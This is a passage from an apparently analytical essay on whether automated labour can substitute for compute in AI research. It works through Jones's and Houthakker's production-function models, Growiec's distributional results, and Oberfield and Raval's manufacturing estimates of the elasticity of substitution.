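Labour raises output in the model by making more techniques eligible. With more labour, a technique can reach a yield of y despite a lower labour efficiency. Once L exceeds y, even the least labour-efficient technique qualifies, since every technique produces at least 1 per unit of labour. The chance of having enough labour is then 100 percent, and more labour can't raise it. The formula is thus valid only while the best technique's output is larger than L. Setting the typical output (N K^β L^α)^(1/(α+β)) equal to L and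 solving for the ratio of inputs gives

L/K = N^(1/β).

If the minimum efficiencies of labour and compute are γ_a and γ_b instead of 1, the right-hand side becomes (γ_b/γ_a) N^(1/β). The original threshold, N^(1/β), is roughly the highest compute efficiency among N techniques. A laboratory that runs all its chips at that efficiency can use at most N^(1/β) units of labour per unit of compute.

With Jones's values of 500 techniques and a β of 2.5, the threshold is about 12. A laboratory that starts with one unit of labour per unit of compute can expect smooth substitution until it has about 12 times as much labour. The table compares the formula with the exact expected output of the best of 500 techniques, for an α of 5, minimum efficiencies of 1 and one unit of compute.

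| Labour per unit of compute | Cobb-Douglas formula | Expected output with 500 techniques |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 12 | 13.2 | 12.6 |
| 24 | 20.9 | 15.8 |
| 120 | 61 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 251 | 17.9 |

Below the threshold, the formula is almost exact. Just above it, extra labour still helps a little, because some laboratories happened to find an unusually compute-efficient technique and need more labour to use it fully. Beyond that, output levels off at about 18, while the formula's value rises to 251. Mixing techniques would not raise this limit, since no mixture can produce more per unit of compute than the best technique alone.

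Jones's first simulation was not designed to reveal this limit. In each round he chose capital per worker between the lowest and highest values that suited any technique in the stock. A laboratory with far too few chips would be below that range, where every technique has more labour than it needs. He also spread his choices evenly across the range, so only a few percent of them would have fallen below one unit of capital per worker.

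The number of techniques, N, that a laboratory needs for a given range grows exponentially with β. To keep substitution smooth until labour per unit of compute has risen a thousandfold, N has to be about 1,000^β.

| Tail exponent of compute efficiency, β | Techniques needed for a thousandfold range |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 |
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 32,000 |
| 2.5 | 32 million |
| 3.3 | about 10 billion |

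Estimates from outside AI don't show which row is realistic. Jones reports that studies of patent values and of scientists' output typically find exponents between 0.5 and 1.5, which would make a thousandfold range fairly easy to reach. He still chose higher exponents for his simulations because an exponent of 2 gives typical jumps of 40 percent, which he thought were too large for a whole economy, though perhaps plausible for a single product.

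Productivity data suggest much thinner tails. Kortum notes that, by most econometric estimates, a 1 percent increase in the stock of past research raises productivity by less than 0.1 percent. In Jones's model that percentage is 1/(α+β), so α + β would have to be above 10. If capital's exponent is one third, β is above 3.3, as in the last row of the table. The two kinds of evidence imply stocks that differ by a factor of hundreds of thousands or more. Neither measures the compute efficiency of research methods, so both are only rough guides to an AI laboratory.

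The relevant range may also be smaller than a thousandfold. If AI systems multiply a laboratory's cognitive labour by 10, a β of 2.5 requires only about 320 techniques, provided the laboratory starts with one unit of labour per unit of compute. A laboratory that already uses several units of labour per unit of compute starts closer to the threshold, and the factor by which it can still increase that ratio is the threshold divided by its current ratio.

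### The short run and the long run

*Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions* (Jones 2003), an earlier draft of the model, had a different purpose. It set out to reconcile two sets of facts. Economies have grown steadily for more than a century while computers and other equipment have become ever cheaper, and standard growth theory can accommodate both only if the production function is Cobb-Douglas. But a Cobb-Douglas function implies that capital's share of income is constant, and Jones found that the share often changes. Between 1960 and 1996, it fell from 41 to 22 percent in the American motor vehicle industry and rose from 13 to 46 percent in leather. Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour were also below the Cobb-Douglas value of 1, although Jones did not find any one study especially convincing.

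Jones proposed that inputs are hard to substitute in the short run but that production is Cobb-Douglas in the long run. In the short run a producer is tied to its current technique, so σ is low and shares vary. In the long run it can find and adopt techniques that suit a new ratio of inputs, and σ is 1 if the techniques' efficiencies follow Pareto distributions. Data on shares and estimates of σ mostly reflect the short run, while steady growth reflects the long run. Jones did not insist on this explanation and mentioned others, such as changes in workers' bargaining power. The simulation in this draft was a weaker test than the later one because he drew a single stock of 300 techniques and measured the slope between only two of them, which was 0.336 against a predicted one third.

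The published model replaces "short run" and "long run" with "local" and "global". The change matters because the global production function covers only techniques the producer already knows, so a laboratory that can switch between them at once has the global function's flexibility today, without waiting for any discovery. But switching usually takes time. León-Ledesma and Satchi (2019), in *Appropriate Technology and Balanced Growth*, include this delay in a related model, where a firm picks its efficiencies from a smooth menu but pays a cost whenever it changes them. Until the firm adjusts, σ is that of its current technique. Full adjustment always raises σ, to exactly 1 if the menu is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Such a line has no end, so the firm never runs out of suitable techniques, whereas a laboratory with a finite stock eventually does.

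A laboratory can adapt by switching between techniques it already knows or by discovering new ones, and these work at different speeds. Suppose its labour suddenly triples while its compute stays the same. At first its researchers carry on with the current technique, and the new labour adds no output. Over the following months the laboratory switches to a known technique that uses less compute and more labour, and output rises roughly as the Cobb-Douglas formula predicts, as long as the new ratio of labour to compute is below the threshold N^(1/β). Beyond that threshold, switching no longer helps, and the laboratory has to wait until it has discovered more techniques.

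Discovering techniques raises the threshold, but slowly if the tail is thin. In Jones's 100-year run, the stock of techniques grows by 10 percent a year, so with a β of 2.5 the threshold grows by 4 percent a year, from about 12 with 500 techniques to about 250 with a million. His economy never comes near the threshold on the labour side, because capital per worker keeps rising. In a laboratory with fixed chips and a rapidly growing number of AI researchers, capital per worker falls. Once the laboratory reaches the threshold, a further tenfold increase in labour is fully useful only if the stock of techniques grows about 320-fold at a β of 2.5, or tenfold at a β of 1.

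## Which distributions give flexibility, and which do not?

Houthakker and Jones both assume that efficiencies follow Pareto distributions and that a technique's labour efficiency is independent of its compute efficiency. Changing either assumption changes σ, and we can use Jones's model to calculate by how much.

Before he settles on Pareto distributions, Jones derives the output of the best technique for any joint distribution of a and b. Among N techniques, the average number that yield more than y is

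N × (chance that b exceeds y/K and a exceeds y/L).

We define typical output as the y at which this number equals 1. A different distribution changes the chance in the brackets, so solving for y gives a different production function. Every technique below is still Leontief unless stated otherwise.

### Thin tails

Under a Weibull distribution, the chance that an efficiency exceeds x is e^(−x^w), where w is the shape parameter. If w is 1, about 1 draw in 150 exceeds 5 and 1 in 22,000 exceeds 10. Under a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, 1 draw in 5 exceeds 5 and 1 in 10 exceeds 10. Every Weibull tail is eventually thinner than every Pareto tail, and a higher w makes the Weibull tail even thinner.

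Suppose both efficiencies follow independent Weibull distributions with the same shape. The chance that a technique yields more than y is then e^(−(y/K)^w) times e^(−(y/L)^w). Setting N times this product equal to 1 and taking logarithms gives

(y/K)^w + (y/L)^w = ln N,

and solving for y gives

y = (ln N)^(1/w) × (K^(−w) + L^(−w))^(−1/w).

This is a CES function with a ρ of −w. Since ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, it follows that σ = 1/(1 + w).

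If w is 1, σ is one half and output is ln N times KL/(K + L). A laboratory with one unit of each input then produces half of ln N. With unlimited labour it produces ln N, so adding labour can at most double its output. For other values of w, adding labour to a laboratory that starts with equal inputs can multiply its output by at most 2^(1/w). This limit is 1.4 if w is 2 and 32 if w is 0.2, the value that corresponds to the σ of 0.83 in Forethought's worked example.

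Discovering more techniques does not make this laboratory more flexible. If w is 1, increasing the number of techniques from 500 to 250,000 doubles its output at every ratio of inputs, but unlimited labour can still at most double it again. But in the Pareto case, a larger stock of techniques widens the range over which labour can replace compute.

Growiec (2011), in *A microfoundation for normalized CES production functions with factor-augmenting technical change*, derives the same σ differently. In his model, the firm picks its efficiencies from a smooth menu of equally rare combinations, whereas Jones's firm takes the best of a random stock. He also points out that the total is not CES if the two shapes differ. In that case, σ varies with the ratio of inputs but stays between the values the two shapes would give separately.

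We can generalise this to other independent distributions using a local tail exponent, which is the percentage by which the chance of exceeding x falls when x rises by 1 percent. In Jones's model, compute's share of output relative to labour's equals the local exponent of b relative to that of a. When labour becomes plentiful, the laboratory moves to techniques with a higher b and a lower a. Pareto exponents are the same everywhere, so the shares do not change and σ is 1. If the tails are thinner than Pareto, the exponent of b rises and that of a falls, so compute's share grows, which means σ is below 1. If both local exponents rise by h percent for each 1 percent rise in efficiency, σ is 1/(1 + h). For a Weibull distribution, h is w.

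The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of efficiency follows a bell curve, lies between the Pareto and the Weibull. It is often hard to distinguish from a Pareto in data, but the two can imply very different values for extra labour. Jones cites research by Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel on German and American patents, in which a Pareto fits the most valuable patents well but a lognormal seems to fit the whole range better. Suppose the logarithms of both efficiencies have a standard deviation of 1, and the laboratory has equal amounts of the two inputs. Then σ is about 0.71 with 500 techniques and 0.78 with a million. Unlimited labour would multiply output by 3.3 in the first case and 5.3 in the second. With 500 techniques and independent Pareto efficiencies with exponents of 1, it would multiply output by 22.

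### Weakest links

Growiec also gives a reason to expect thin tails. He supposes that a technique consists of many parts and is only as efficient as its worst part. His example, from the economist Michael Kremer, is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded because an inexpensive seal failed.

Suppose a technique has 100 parts, each with an efficiency equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance that the worst part exceeds 0.01 is 37 percent, falling to 13 percent for 0.02 and 5 percent for 0.03. Each increase of 0.01 cuts the chance by about the same factor, as in a Weibull distribution with a w of 1. A theorem about extreme values extends this to many other distributions of parts, including the Pareto. Growiec concludes that σ should be one half if techniques are rigid, and between one half and 1 if each technique itself allows some substitution.

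The theorem, however, describes how far the worst part lies above the lowest possible efficiency. If that minimum is zero, the technique's efficiency is approximately Weibull and Growiec's conclusion follows. It does not follow if the minimum is above zero, as in Jones's model. The worst of 20 Pareto draws with an exponent of 1, for example, follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 20. The total is still Cobb-Douglas at first, but with 500 techniques smooth substitution ends once labour per unit of compute has risen by a factor of 1.4. Having many parts that must all work well makes a laboratory less flexible in both cases, but σ falls to one half only when the minimum is zero.

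### Techniques that are good at both

The two efficiencies of a real technique may not be independent. A well-designed method might save both inputs, or saving compute might take a lot of extra thought.

Growiec allows for both possibilities in *A New Class of Production Functions* by linking Jones's two Pareto distributions with a Clayton copula. A copula is a formula that joins two distributions into a joint one while leaving each of them as it was. Let u be the share of techniques whose labour efficiency exceeds some level, and v the share whose compute efficiency exceeds some level. With a Clayton copula, the share that exceeds both levels is

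(u^(−δ) + v^(−δ) − 1)^(−1/δ),

or zero if the expression in brackets is negative. The parameter δ sets the direction and strength of the link. As δ approaches 0, the formula becomes u times v, which is independence. In that case, 1 technique in 10,000 is in the top hundredth for both efficiencies. If δ is 1, 1 in 199 is, so about half of the techniques that are outstanding in one respect are outstanding in the other. If δ is −0.5, no technique is in the top quarter for both.

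When both Pareto exponents equal α, the same steps as before lead to a CES function with

σ = 1/(1 + αδ).

σ therefore falls below 1 with positive dependence and rises above 1 with negative dependence. If the exponents differ, σ varies but stays on the same side of 1. The table shows typical output for one unit of compute and 500 techniques, with both exponents and both minimum efficiencies equal to 1.

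| Labour | Good at both (δ = 1, σ = 0.5) | Independent (δ = 0, σ = 1) | Good at one (δ = −0.5, σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 22 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 455 | 71 | 16 |
| 100 | 496 | 224 | 111 |
| 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

All three laboratories have the same ceiling, because it depends only on the best compute efficiency among the 500 techniques, which the copula doesn't change. They differ in how much they produce before labour becomes plentiful. If δ is 1, a laboratory with equal inputs already has a technique that uses both compute and labour efficiently, so it starts at half its ceiling and more labour can at most double its output. A low σ can therefore be a sign of good techniques. If δ is −0.5, the laboratory starts far below its ceiling, and more labour can multiply its output by more than a hundred.

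Negative dependence also limits what further search can achieve. With a δ of −0.5, a laboratory with one unit of each input can never produce more than 4, however many techniques it discovers. Growiec calls this "fishing out", meaning that eventually every technique that improves one efficiency worsens the other.

Growiec disputes Jones's view that the shape of a single technique hardly matters. The shape does matter unless the Pareto distributions are independent. When αδ is 1, the total has a σ of one half if each technique is rigid, and two thirds if each technique has a σ of one half. Growiec had no evidence on how efficiencies depend on each other in practice, and chose the Clayton copula to show that Pareto distributions alone do not imply a Cobb-Douglas function.

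### Equal proportions

As δ approaches infinity, the two efficiencies become proportional. In the limit, every technique uses compute and labour in the same ratio, and techniques differ only in overall quality, q. If we choose units so that this ratio is one to one, output is q times the smaller of K and L. The technique with the highest q is best for any inputs, so the laboratory has no reason to switch techniques when its inputs change. Research as a whole therefore has a σ of 0, as each technique does.

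A heavy tail doesn't change this. If q follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, the best of 500 techniques typically has a q of 500. The laboratory then produces 500 with one unit of each input, and still produces 500 if only labour rises to 1,000 units. Once it has enough labour to run its chips with the best technique, extra labour can raise output only by finding better techniques. Finding twice as many techniques would typically double output.

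Evidence from growth or patent values that overall quality follows a Pareto distribution is therefore compatible with both a σ of 0 and a σ of 1. Labour can replace compute only if techniques also differ in the ratio of inputs they need.

### A permanent compute floor

In the cases so far, a laboratory's compute floor falls as it discovers better techniques. Suppose instead that no technique, discovered or not, can use less than f units of compute per unit of output. Then output cannot exceed K/f, however much labour the laboratory has.

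Below that limit, the laboratory can still look flexible. One example uses Jones's independent Pareto efficiencies with exponents of 1 and excludes all techniques that need less than a hundredth of a unit of compute, so f is 0.01. The table shows typical output for one unit of compute.

| Techniques | Labour | Without a permanent floor | With a floor of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 22 | 20 |
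| 500 | 10 | 71 | 50 |
| 500 | unlimited | 500 | 83 |
| 1,000,000 | unlimited | 1,000,000 | 100 |

With equal inputs, the floor reduces the laboratory's output by only a tenth, and σ is 0.9. At 10 units of labour, σ is 0.75. In this example, σ equals 1 minus half the ratio of the laboratory's output to K/f, until there is enough labour for every technique, after which σ is 0. A laboratory with balanced inputs could therefore measure a σ close to 1 and still be unable to raise its output more than fivefold, even with unlimited labour and search.

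### Working backwards from the total

In 1968, the economist David Levhari worked backwards in Houthakker's model, from a given aggregate production function to the distribution of plants that must lie behind it. According to Growiec (2008), *Production functions and distributions of unit factor productivities*, Levhari found that a Cobb-Douglas function requires a Pareto distribution, and he also found the density that produces a CES function.

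A simple case has a σ of one half. Suppose all plants need the same staff and differ only in their compute need per unit of output, x. One unit of labour staffs plants with a total capacity of 2, no plant has an x below one half, and above that the density of capacity is proportional to x^(−3/2). If the plants with the lowest needs run first, K units of compute produce 2K/(K + 1). With L units of labour and L times as many plants, output is 2KL/(K + L), which is the CES function with equal weights and a σ of one half. Output can't exceed 2K because every plant needs at least half a unit of compute per unit of output. In Levhari's setting, any CES total with a σ below 1 has a minimum compute need of this kind.

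Levhari's density leads to a CES function but is not a Weibull distribution, even though Weibull efficiencies also lead to a CES function. Growiec attributes the difference to the choices producers have. In Levhari's model they can only run or shut down, whereas in Growiec's and Jones's models they can choose among techniques.

According to Agaltsov and colleagues, rigid plants that differ in their needs for both inputs can add up to a CES total with any finite σ above 0, but only if output less than doubles when both inputs double. *On the injectivity of the generalized Radon transform arising in a model* (2015) proves that, under mild conditions, at most one distribution of rigid plants can produce a given total. So in Houthakker's model, someone who knew the total exactly could in principle work out the distribution of plants.

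In Jones's model, the distributions can be inferred from the production function only if the two efficiencies are independent. Growiec shows that a Cobb-Douglas function then implies Pareto distributions, and a CES function implies Weibull distributions. Without independence, a σ of one half could come from Weibull efficiencies with a w of 1, or from Pareto efficiencies with an α of 1 and a δ of 1. If a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips went from 500 techniques to 250,000, its ceiling would double in the Weibull case and rise 500-fold in the Pareto case. So even with a perfect measurement of σ, the laboratory would not know how much it could gain from further discoveries.

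### Steady growth from thin tails

Kortum's argument for Pareto tails does not hold if ideas are combinations of ingredients, as in Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth*. There are so many combinations that Pareto tails would make growth explode, and even lognormal tails would make it accelerate. Jones proves that growth is steady only if the local tail exponent eventually rises in proportion to a power of x. The Weibull distribution has this property, and so does the normal distribution, whose tail resembles that of a Weibull with a w of 2. If the two efficiencies were independent and both had tails of this kind, σ would be 1/(1 + w), which is one half for exponential tails and about one third for normal ones. Steady growth therefore suggests a σ of 1 if the number of ideas grows exponentially, but a σ below 1 if it grows as fast as the number of combinations.

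Jones also compares the two accounts using data that depend less on patent law than raw patent counts do. Kelly, Papanikolaou, Seru and Taddy searched the text of American patents for breakthroughs, meaning patents unlike earlier ones but related to later ones. The yearly number of breakthroughs rose about fourfold between 1900 and 1980 and more than 20-fold over the century. This fits the combinations account better than Kortum's constant flow, though not perfectly, because the number collapsed during the Second World War and was fairly stable from 1950 to 1980. Patents also increased between 1950 and 1990 in 121 of the 129 technology classes Jones examined.

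This evidence weakens the case for a σ of 1 but doesn't establish a lower value, because each idea in this model, as in Kortum's, has only one productivity.

Even if σ is below 1, a laboratory with fixed chips may not soon stop improving. With n ingredients, the number of techniques N is 2^n, so ln N is proportional to n. If w is 1, doubling the number of ingredients doubles the output ceiling. Going from 20 ingredients to 40, for example, raises N from about a million to about a trillion.

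Nobody could test a trillion techniques. Jones recalls the economist George Akerlof's remark that most combinations must be like chicken ice cream, and suggests that researchers can discard such bad ideas quickly. An AI laboratory would have to do this without running an experiment. If it needed a training run to rule out even bad ideas, compute would limit the search for techniques as well as their use.

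The table lists σ and the output ceiling for a laboratory with K units of compute and N known techniques. Where efficiencies follow a Pareto distribution, their minimum is 1.

| Assumption about techniques | σ | Is there an output ceiling? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Pareto | 1, until labour per unit of compute reaches about N^(1/β) | Yes, about K × N^(1/β) |
| Independent Weibull, shape w | 1/(1 + w) | Yes, about K × (ln N)^(1/w) |
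| Independent lognormal | Below 1, slowly approaching 1 as N grows | Yes, and it rises with N |
| Pareto with equal exponents α, good at both (δ above 0) | 1/(1 + αδ), below 1 | Yes, about K × N^(1/α) |
| Pareto with equal exponents α, good at one (δ below 0) | 1/(1 + αδ), above 1, until labour per unit of compute reaches about N^(1/α) | Yes, about K × N^(1/α) |
| Equal proportions | 0 | Yes, K × the best compute efficiency, which rises with N |
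| Independent Pareto with a permanent compute floor f | Close to 1 at first, then falling | Yes, at most K/f however large N is |

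## Do rigid plants add up to flexible industries in the data?

It is hard to check whether the efficiencies of AI research techniques follow the distributions that Houthakker and Jones assumed, because nobody has a list of all the techniques with their compute and labour needs. Factories are easier to study because the US Census of Manufactures records what each one spends on labour and how much capital (machines and buildings) it owns. Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, used these records to estimate σ between capital and labour for American manufacturing as a whole. Their estimate is between 0.5 and 0.7, above the σ of a typical plant but below the Cobb-Douglas value of 1.

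### A formula without Pareto distributions

When wages rise relative to the price of capital, an industry can save labour in two ways. Each plant can use more capital per worker, as far as its own σ allows. Customers can also switch to plants that use little labour, because the costs of those plants, and therefore their prices, rise less. Oberfield and Raval extend earlier work by the economist Kazuo Sato to show that the industry's σ is a weighted average of the two responses:

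σ of the industry = (1 − χ) × σ of a plant + χ × ε.

Here ε is the elasticity of substitution between the plants' products. If ε is 3 and one product's price rises 1 percent relative to another's, customers buy about 3 percent less of the first product relative to the second.

The weight χ measures how much plants differ in capital's share of their spending on capital and labour. It is the variance of those shares, weighted by plant size, divided by S(1 − S), where S is capital's share in the whole industry. If every plant has the same capital share, χ is 0 and the industry is exactly as rigid as its plants. If some plants use only capital and the others only labour, χ is 1 and the industry's σ depends entirely on its customers.

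The formula holds for any distribution of plants, because χ is measured directly from the data. But it gives σ only at current prices. When prices change, cost shares change, and so does χ. We therefore can't infer from a high σ today that σ would stay high after a large price change.

### Two rigid research lines

Suppose a laboratory splits its budget equally between two fully rigid research lines. One line spends 10 percent of its money on compute and the other spends 90 percent, with the rest going to researchers. Compute's share of the whole budget is 50 percent and each line is 40 points away from that, so χ is 0.4² divided by 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.64. The first term of the formula is zero because neither line has any flexibility, so σ is 0.64 times ε.

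If the two lines' results are good substitutes for each other, with an ε of 2, the laboratory has a σ of 1.28. If researchers' wages rise by 1 percent, the labour-heavy line becomes 0.9 percent more expensive and the compute-heavy line 0.1 percent. With an ε of 2, this difference of 0.8 points changes the ratio of the lines' results by 1.6 percent, so the laboratory does about 0.8 percent less labour-heavy work and 0.8 percent more compute-heavy work. The compute-heavy line has nine tenths of the compute and the labour-heavy line has nine tenths of the labour, so the laboratory uses 0.64 percent more compute and 0.64 percent less labour. Its ratio of compute to labour rises by 1.28 percent, although the ratio within each line stays the same.

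If progress requires findings from both lines, so that ε is 0.5, σ drops to 0.32. (Oberfield and Raval assume an ε above 1 because their plants set prices, and with a lower ε a plant could always earn more by raising its price. A laboratory dividing its own budget sets no prices, so the formula also works for lower values.) If the lines instead spend 40 and 60 percent on compute, χ is 0.04, and σ stays below 0.1 for both values of ε.

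The last column of the table shows how much unlimited labour could add to the laboratory's output if its compute stayed fixed. This calculation goes beyond the formula by assuming that ε is the same for every mix of results.

| Compute's share of cost in the two lines | χ | ε | σ | Most that extra labour can add to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 90% | 0.64 | 2 | 1.28 | 178% |
| 10% and 90% | 0.64 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 25% |
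| 40% and 60% | 0.04 | 2 | 0.08 | 4% |
| 40% and 60% | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 1% |

Even the laboratory in the first row has an output ceiling, which it reaches at about eight times its original labour. By then its σ has fallen from 1.28 to 0.

### How flexible are American plants?

To estimate a plant's σ, economists need to see how it responds when labour becomes more expensive for reasons unrelated to its technology. Oberfield and Raval use a method from Raval's earlier work, which compares plants in the same industry that face different local wages. The census covers more than 180,000 plants every five years. Areas with high wages tend to keep them (the correlation between local wages in 1990 and 2000 is 0.93), so most plants have had time to adapt.

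In American plants, labour's share of spending is larger where wages are higher. If a plant's σ were 1, that share would be the same whatever the local wage, so σ is below 1. Estimates from the five censuses between 1987 and 2007 range from roughly 0.3 to 0.5.

Wages may be high in some places because workers there are unusually productive, which would push these estimates towards 1. Oberfield and Raval therefore re-estimate using only wage differences that probably have other causes. Climate is one, since people accept lower pay to live somewhere pleasant. Another is how well local industries outside manufacturing are doing, which affects what factory workers could earn elsewhere. This gives estimates from 0.3 to 0.6. Comparing plants within the same firm gives higher values, from 0.55 to 0.65, but Oberfield and Raval suspect that these are too high because firms often pay similar wages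 everywhere, so their plants face smaller wage differences than local averages suggest.

Plants within an industry have fairly similar capital shares. In 1987, χ averaged 0.1 and was below 0.2 in every industry. The gap between capital-intensive and labour-intensive plants would have to more than triple for χ to reach 0.2.

But customers switch readily between plants. Oberfield and Raval infer ε from the ratio of plants' revenue to their costs, because a plant can charge a high markup only if its customers have no close alternative. In 1987, ε was between 3 and 7, depending on the industry. Plants also buy a lot of materials, which makes their total costs less sensitive to wages. Adjusting for this lowers the number used in the formula to 2.9 on average.

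With an average plant σ of 0.43, the formula gives 0.9 × 0.43 + 0.1 × 2.9, or 0.68, which matches the average industry σ that Oberfield and Raval report. Substitution between industries raises the figure for all of manufacturing to 0.72, and substitution inside plants accounts for 58 percent of that. If American plants were as rigid as Houthakker's but differed from one another only as much as they do now, the formula would give an industry σ of about 0.3.

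The trend in σ over time is less clear. The 2021 article reports a decline from 0.72 in 1987 to 0.54 in 2007, about half of it because customers became less willing to switch between plants. An earlier draft of *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2014) found a slight rise, from 0.67 in 1972 to 0.73 in 2007, and summarised σ as stable at about 0.7, which Epoch AI later borrowed for AI. The draft kept the plants' σ and ε at their 1987 values and let only the mix of plants change. When the article does the same with 1997 values, σ falls slightly, from 0.60 to 0.54. The direction of the trend thus depends on the method, but all of these values are well below 1.

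### Would the method have detected Houthakker's economy?

The formula above assumes a fixed set of plants that grow and shrink, while Houthakker's plants either run or stand idle. In a footnote to the draft, Oberfield and Raval explain why they would still have found the mechanism that makes Houthakker's total flexible.

In Houthakker's model, the plants that run, taken together, split their spending between the two inputs in the same proportions at any wage. Plants in high-wage and low-wage areas would therefore have the same average capital share. Oberfield and Raval's comparison would give a plant σ of 1, even though no single plant can substitute one input for the other. Capacity limits keep plants from expanding when their costs fall, which has the same effect as an ε of 1. With both values at 1, the formula would give an industry σ of 1 for any χ.

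In the real data, plants in high-wage areas spend a larger share on labour, so American manufacturing does not behave like Houthakker's economy with Pareto-distributed efficiencies.

The 2021 article also explicitly accounts for plants opening and closing, and derives lower and upper bounds on manufacturing's σ that average 0.35 and 0.65 across years. The lower bound excludes opening and closing and relies on how individual plants change over time. Oberfield and Raval's *Supplement to “Micro Data and Macro Technology”* (2021) reports that a plant's σ is about 0.21 in the short run and 0.34 after full adjustment. Other versions of this calculation give long-run values between 0.08 and 0.61, so the exact figure is uncertain, but none is close to 1.

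These results also bear on Jones's model. A firm that opens a plant in a high-wage area can choose any technique known at the time, and the draft points out that comparisons between areas include the effects of this choice. If the techniques' efficiencies followed independent Pareto distributions, firms' choices would again leave the average split of spending the same across areas, and the measured σ would be 1. A plant σ of 0.3 to 0.5 suggests that known manufacturing techniques are less varied than Jones assumed, or that plants are slow to use the full range.

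### The case for a long-run σ of 1

Comparisons between areas cannot measure the flexibility firms would gain by inventing new techniques if labour became expensive everywhere, because all American plants draw on the same national stock of techniques. Jones expected such inventions to raise σ to 1 in the long run.

Oberfield and Raval model such inventions in the supplement. If σ is below 1, a rise in wages increases labour's share of spending, which makes it more profitable to invent things that complement labour. Those inventions make labour's contribution cheaper, and its share falls part of the way back. The long-run σ therefore lies between the short-run σ and 1. If the short-run σ is 1 − g, the long-run σ is 1 − g/(1 + kg), where k is larger if inventors can easily build on past inventions of the same kind. With a short-run σ of 0.6, the long-run σ is 0.71 if k is 1 and 0.87 if k is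 5. It reaches 1 only if k is infinite.

The main evidence for a long-run σ of exactly 1 is that the shares of income going to labour and capital are stable. León-Ledesma and Satchi (2015), in *Appropriate Technology and the Labour Share*, plot these shares for the United States since 1929 and Britain since 1921, and argue that they are far more stable over long periods than over short ones. Equipment has become steadily cheaper relative to other goods. If σ were always below 1, this fall in price should have raised labour's share, but most economists believe that labour's share has stayed constant or fallen. León-Ledesma and Satchi therefore favour a σ that starts below 1 and rises to 1.

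The argument is weaker than it looks, partly because shares are not very stable. Jones found a clear trend in capital's share, of at least a tenth of a percentage point a year, in 22 of 35 American industries between 1960 and 1996. He also cites Olivier Blanchard's finding that capital's share rose from about 32 to 40 percent in France, Germany, Italy and Spain during the 1980s and 1990s. In American manufacturing, labour's share fell from 73 percent in 1970 to 55 percent in 2011.

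Trends in income shares can't settle the value of σ, because technical progress can also change those shares. Machines that replace workers lower labour's share at any σ. Oberfield and Raval estimate that rising wages alone would have increased labour's share of manufacturing income by about a tenth of a percentage point a year since 1970. They attribute its actual fall to changes in technology and other shifts in the demand for labour. Shares can also stay constant for decades with σ below 1, if rising wages and labour-saving progress happen to offset each other.

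This is also why historical data alone cannot reveal σ, as Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and Miguel Rodriguez proved in 1978. In their draft, Oberfield and Raval estimated σ from the same history of American manufacturing under three assumptions about technical progress. Their estimate was 1.91 if progress favours neither input, 0.56 if it favours one input at a constant rate (with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.05 to 1.07), and 0.69 if that rate can change smoothly over time. Thomas Piketty's estimate of 1.3 to 1.6 for the whole economy does not allow for progress that favours one input, according to the draft, so it is weak evidence for a σ above 1.

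*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) provides the broadest evidence against a σ of 1. It collects 3,186 estimates from 121 studies and finds an average of 0.5 after correcting for selective publication. The uncorrected average is 0.9, close enough to 1 to make a Cobb-Douglas function look reasonable, but the less precise estimates tend to be higher, which is a sign of selection. Researchers who find a negative σ are likely to try another method because a negative value makes little economic sense, while an estimate that is too high by the same amount does not look suspicious.

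Gechert and colleagues then give more weight to the methods they consider best. They prefer comparisons between industries to comparisons between countries, and estimates that use the return to capital to those that rely on wages alone. This lowers the average to 0.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval that extends up to 0.6. The correction for selective publication seems more secure than this step, because differences between countries may partly reflect slow adjustments, such as the growth of new industries, that belong in a long-run σ for a whole economy. The collection also mixes estimates for firms, industries and countries, so 0.3 does not directly contradict Oberfield and Raval's higher figure for manufacturing.

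### Is 1 a natural limit?

The estimates for poorer countries in the 2014 draft show that aggregation can also raise σ above 1. Oberfield and Raval used factory records from each country to estimate a manufacturing σ of 0.81 for Chile, 0.84 for Colombia and 1.15 for India. They used American values for the plants' σ and for ε, and did not measure how flexible plants are in these countries. Most of the difference in σ between India and the United States comes from χ, which averages 0.30 in India, three times the American value. Indian plants differ more in how they combine capital and labour, perhaps because old and new technologies operate side by side.

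Aggregation thus raises σ whenever plants differ and customers can switch between their products more readily than the plants can switch between inputs. The size of the increase depends on χ and ε, and neither tends toward a value that makes σ equal 1. Houthakker and Jones got exactly 1 because they assumed distributions that produce it. Evidence from American manufacturing points to a value below 1, at least for existing techniques. The long-run value, after firms have had time to invent new techniques, is still disputed.

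Factory data cannot provide the corresponding numbers for AI research, where projects may differ much more in their use of compute than American plants do in their use of capital. A laboratory could calculate χ by recording what each project spends on chips and on researchers. Estimating ε would be harder because research results have no market price, so the laboratory would have to judge how well one project's findings can replace another's.

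## How do these models apply to an AI laboratory?

Houthakker's model fits the ideas that a laboratory tests, and Jones's fits the methods it uses to test them.

A plant in Houthakker's model corresponds to an idea that the laboratory can test once, such as a particular change to a training recipe. The test needs fixed amounts of compute and labour, and the laboratory runs it if the idea is worth more than those inputs would add elsewhere. In the invented laboratory with 100 units of compute, if a unit of compute is worth 0.9 and a person-week 0.5, the large experiment uses inputs worth 9.5 to test an idea worth 10, so the laboratory runs it. The small experiment uses inputs worth 3.4 to test an idea worth only 3, so the laboratory doesn't run it. If labour becomes plentiful, a person-week might be worth 0.1 and a unit of compute 1.2. The large experiment's inputs are then worth 12.1 and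 the small one's 1.7, so the laboratory runs the small experiment instead.

Jones objected to capacity limits because a producer can use a good technique for everything it makes, but such limits are natural for ideas under test. Once a laboratory knows that a change helps, testing it again adds almost nothing. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, makes this point about research in general: two copies of a paper are worth no more than one.

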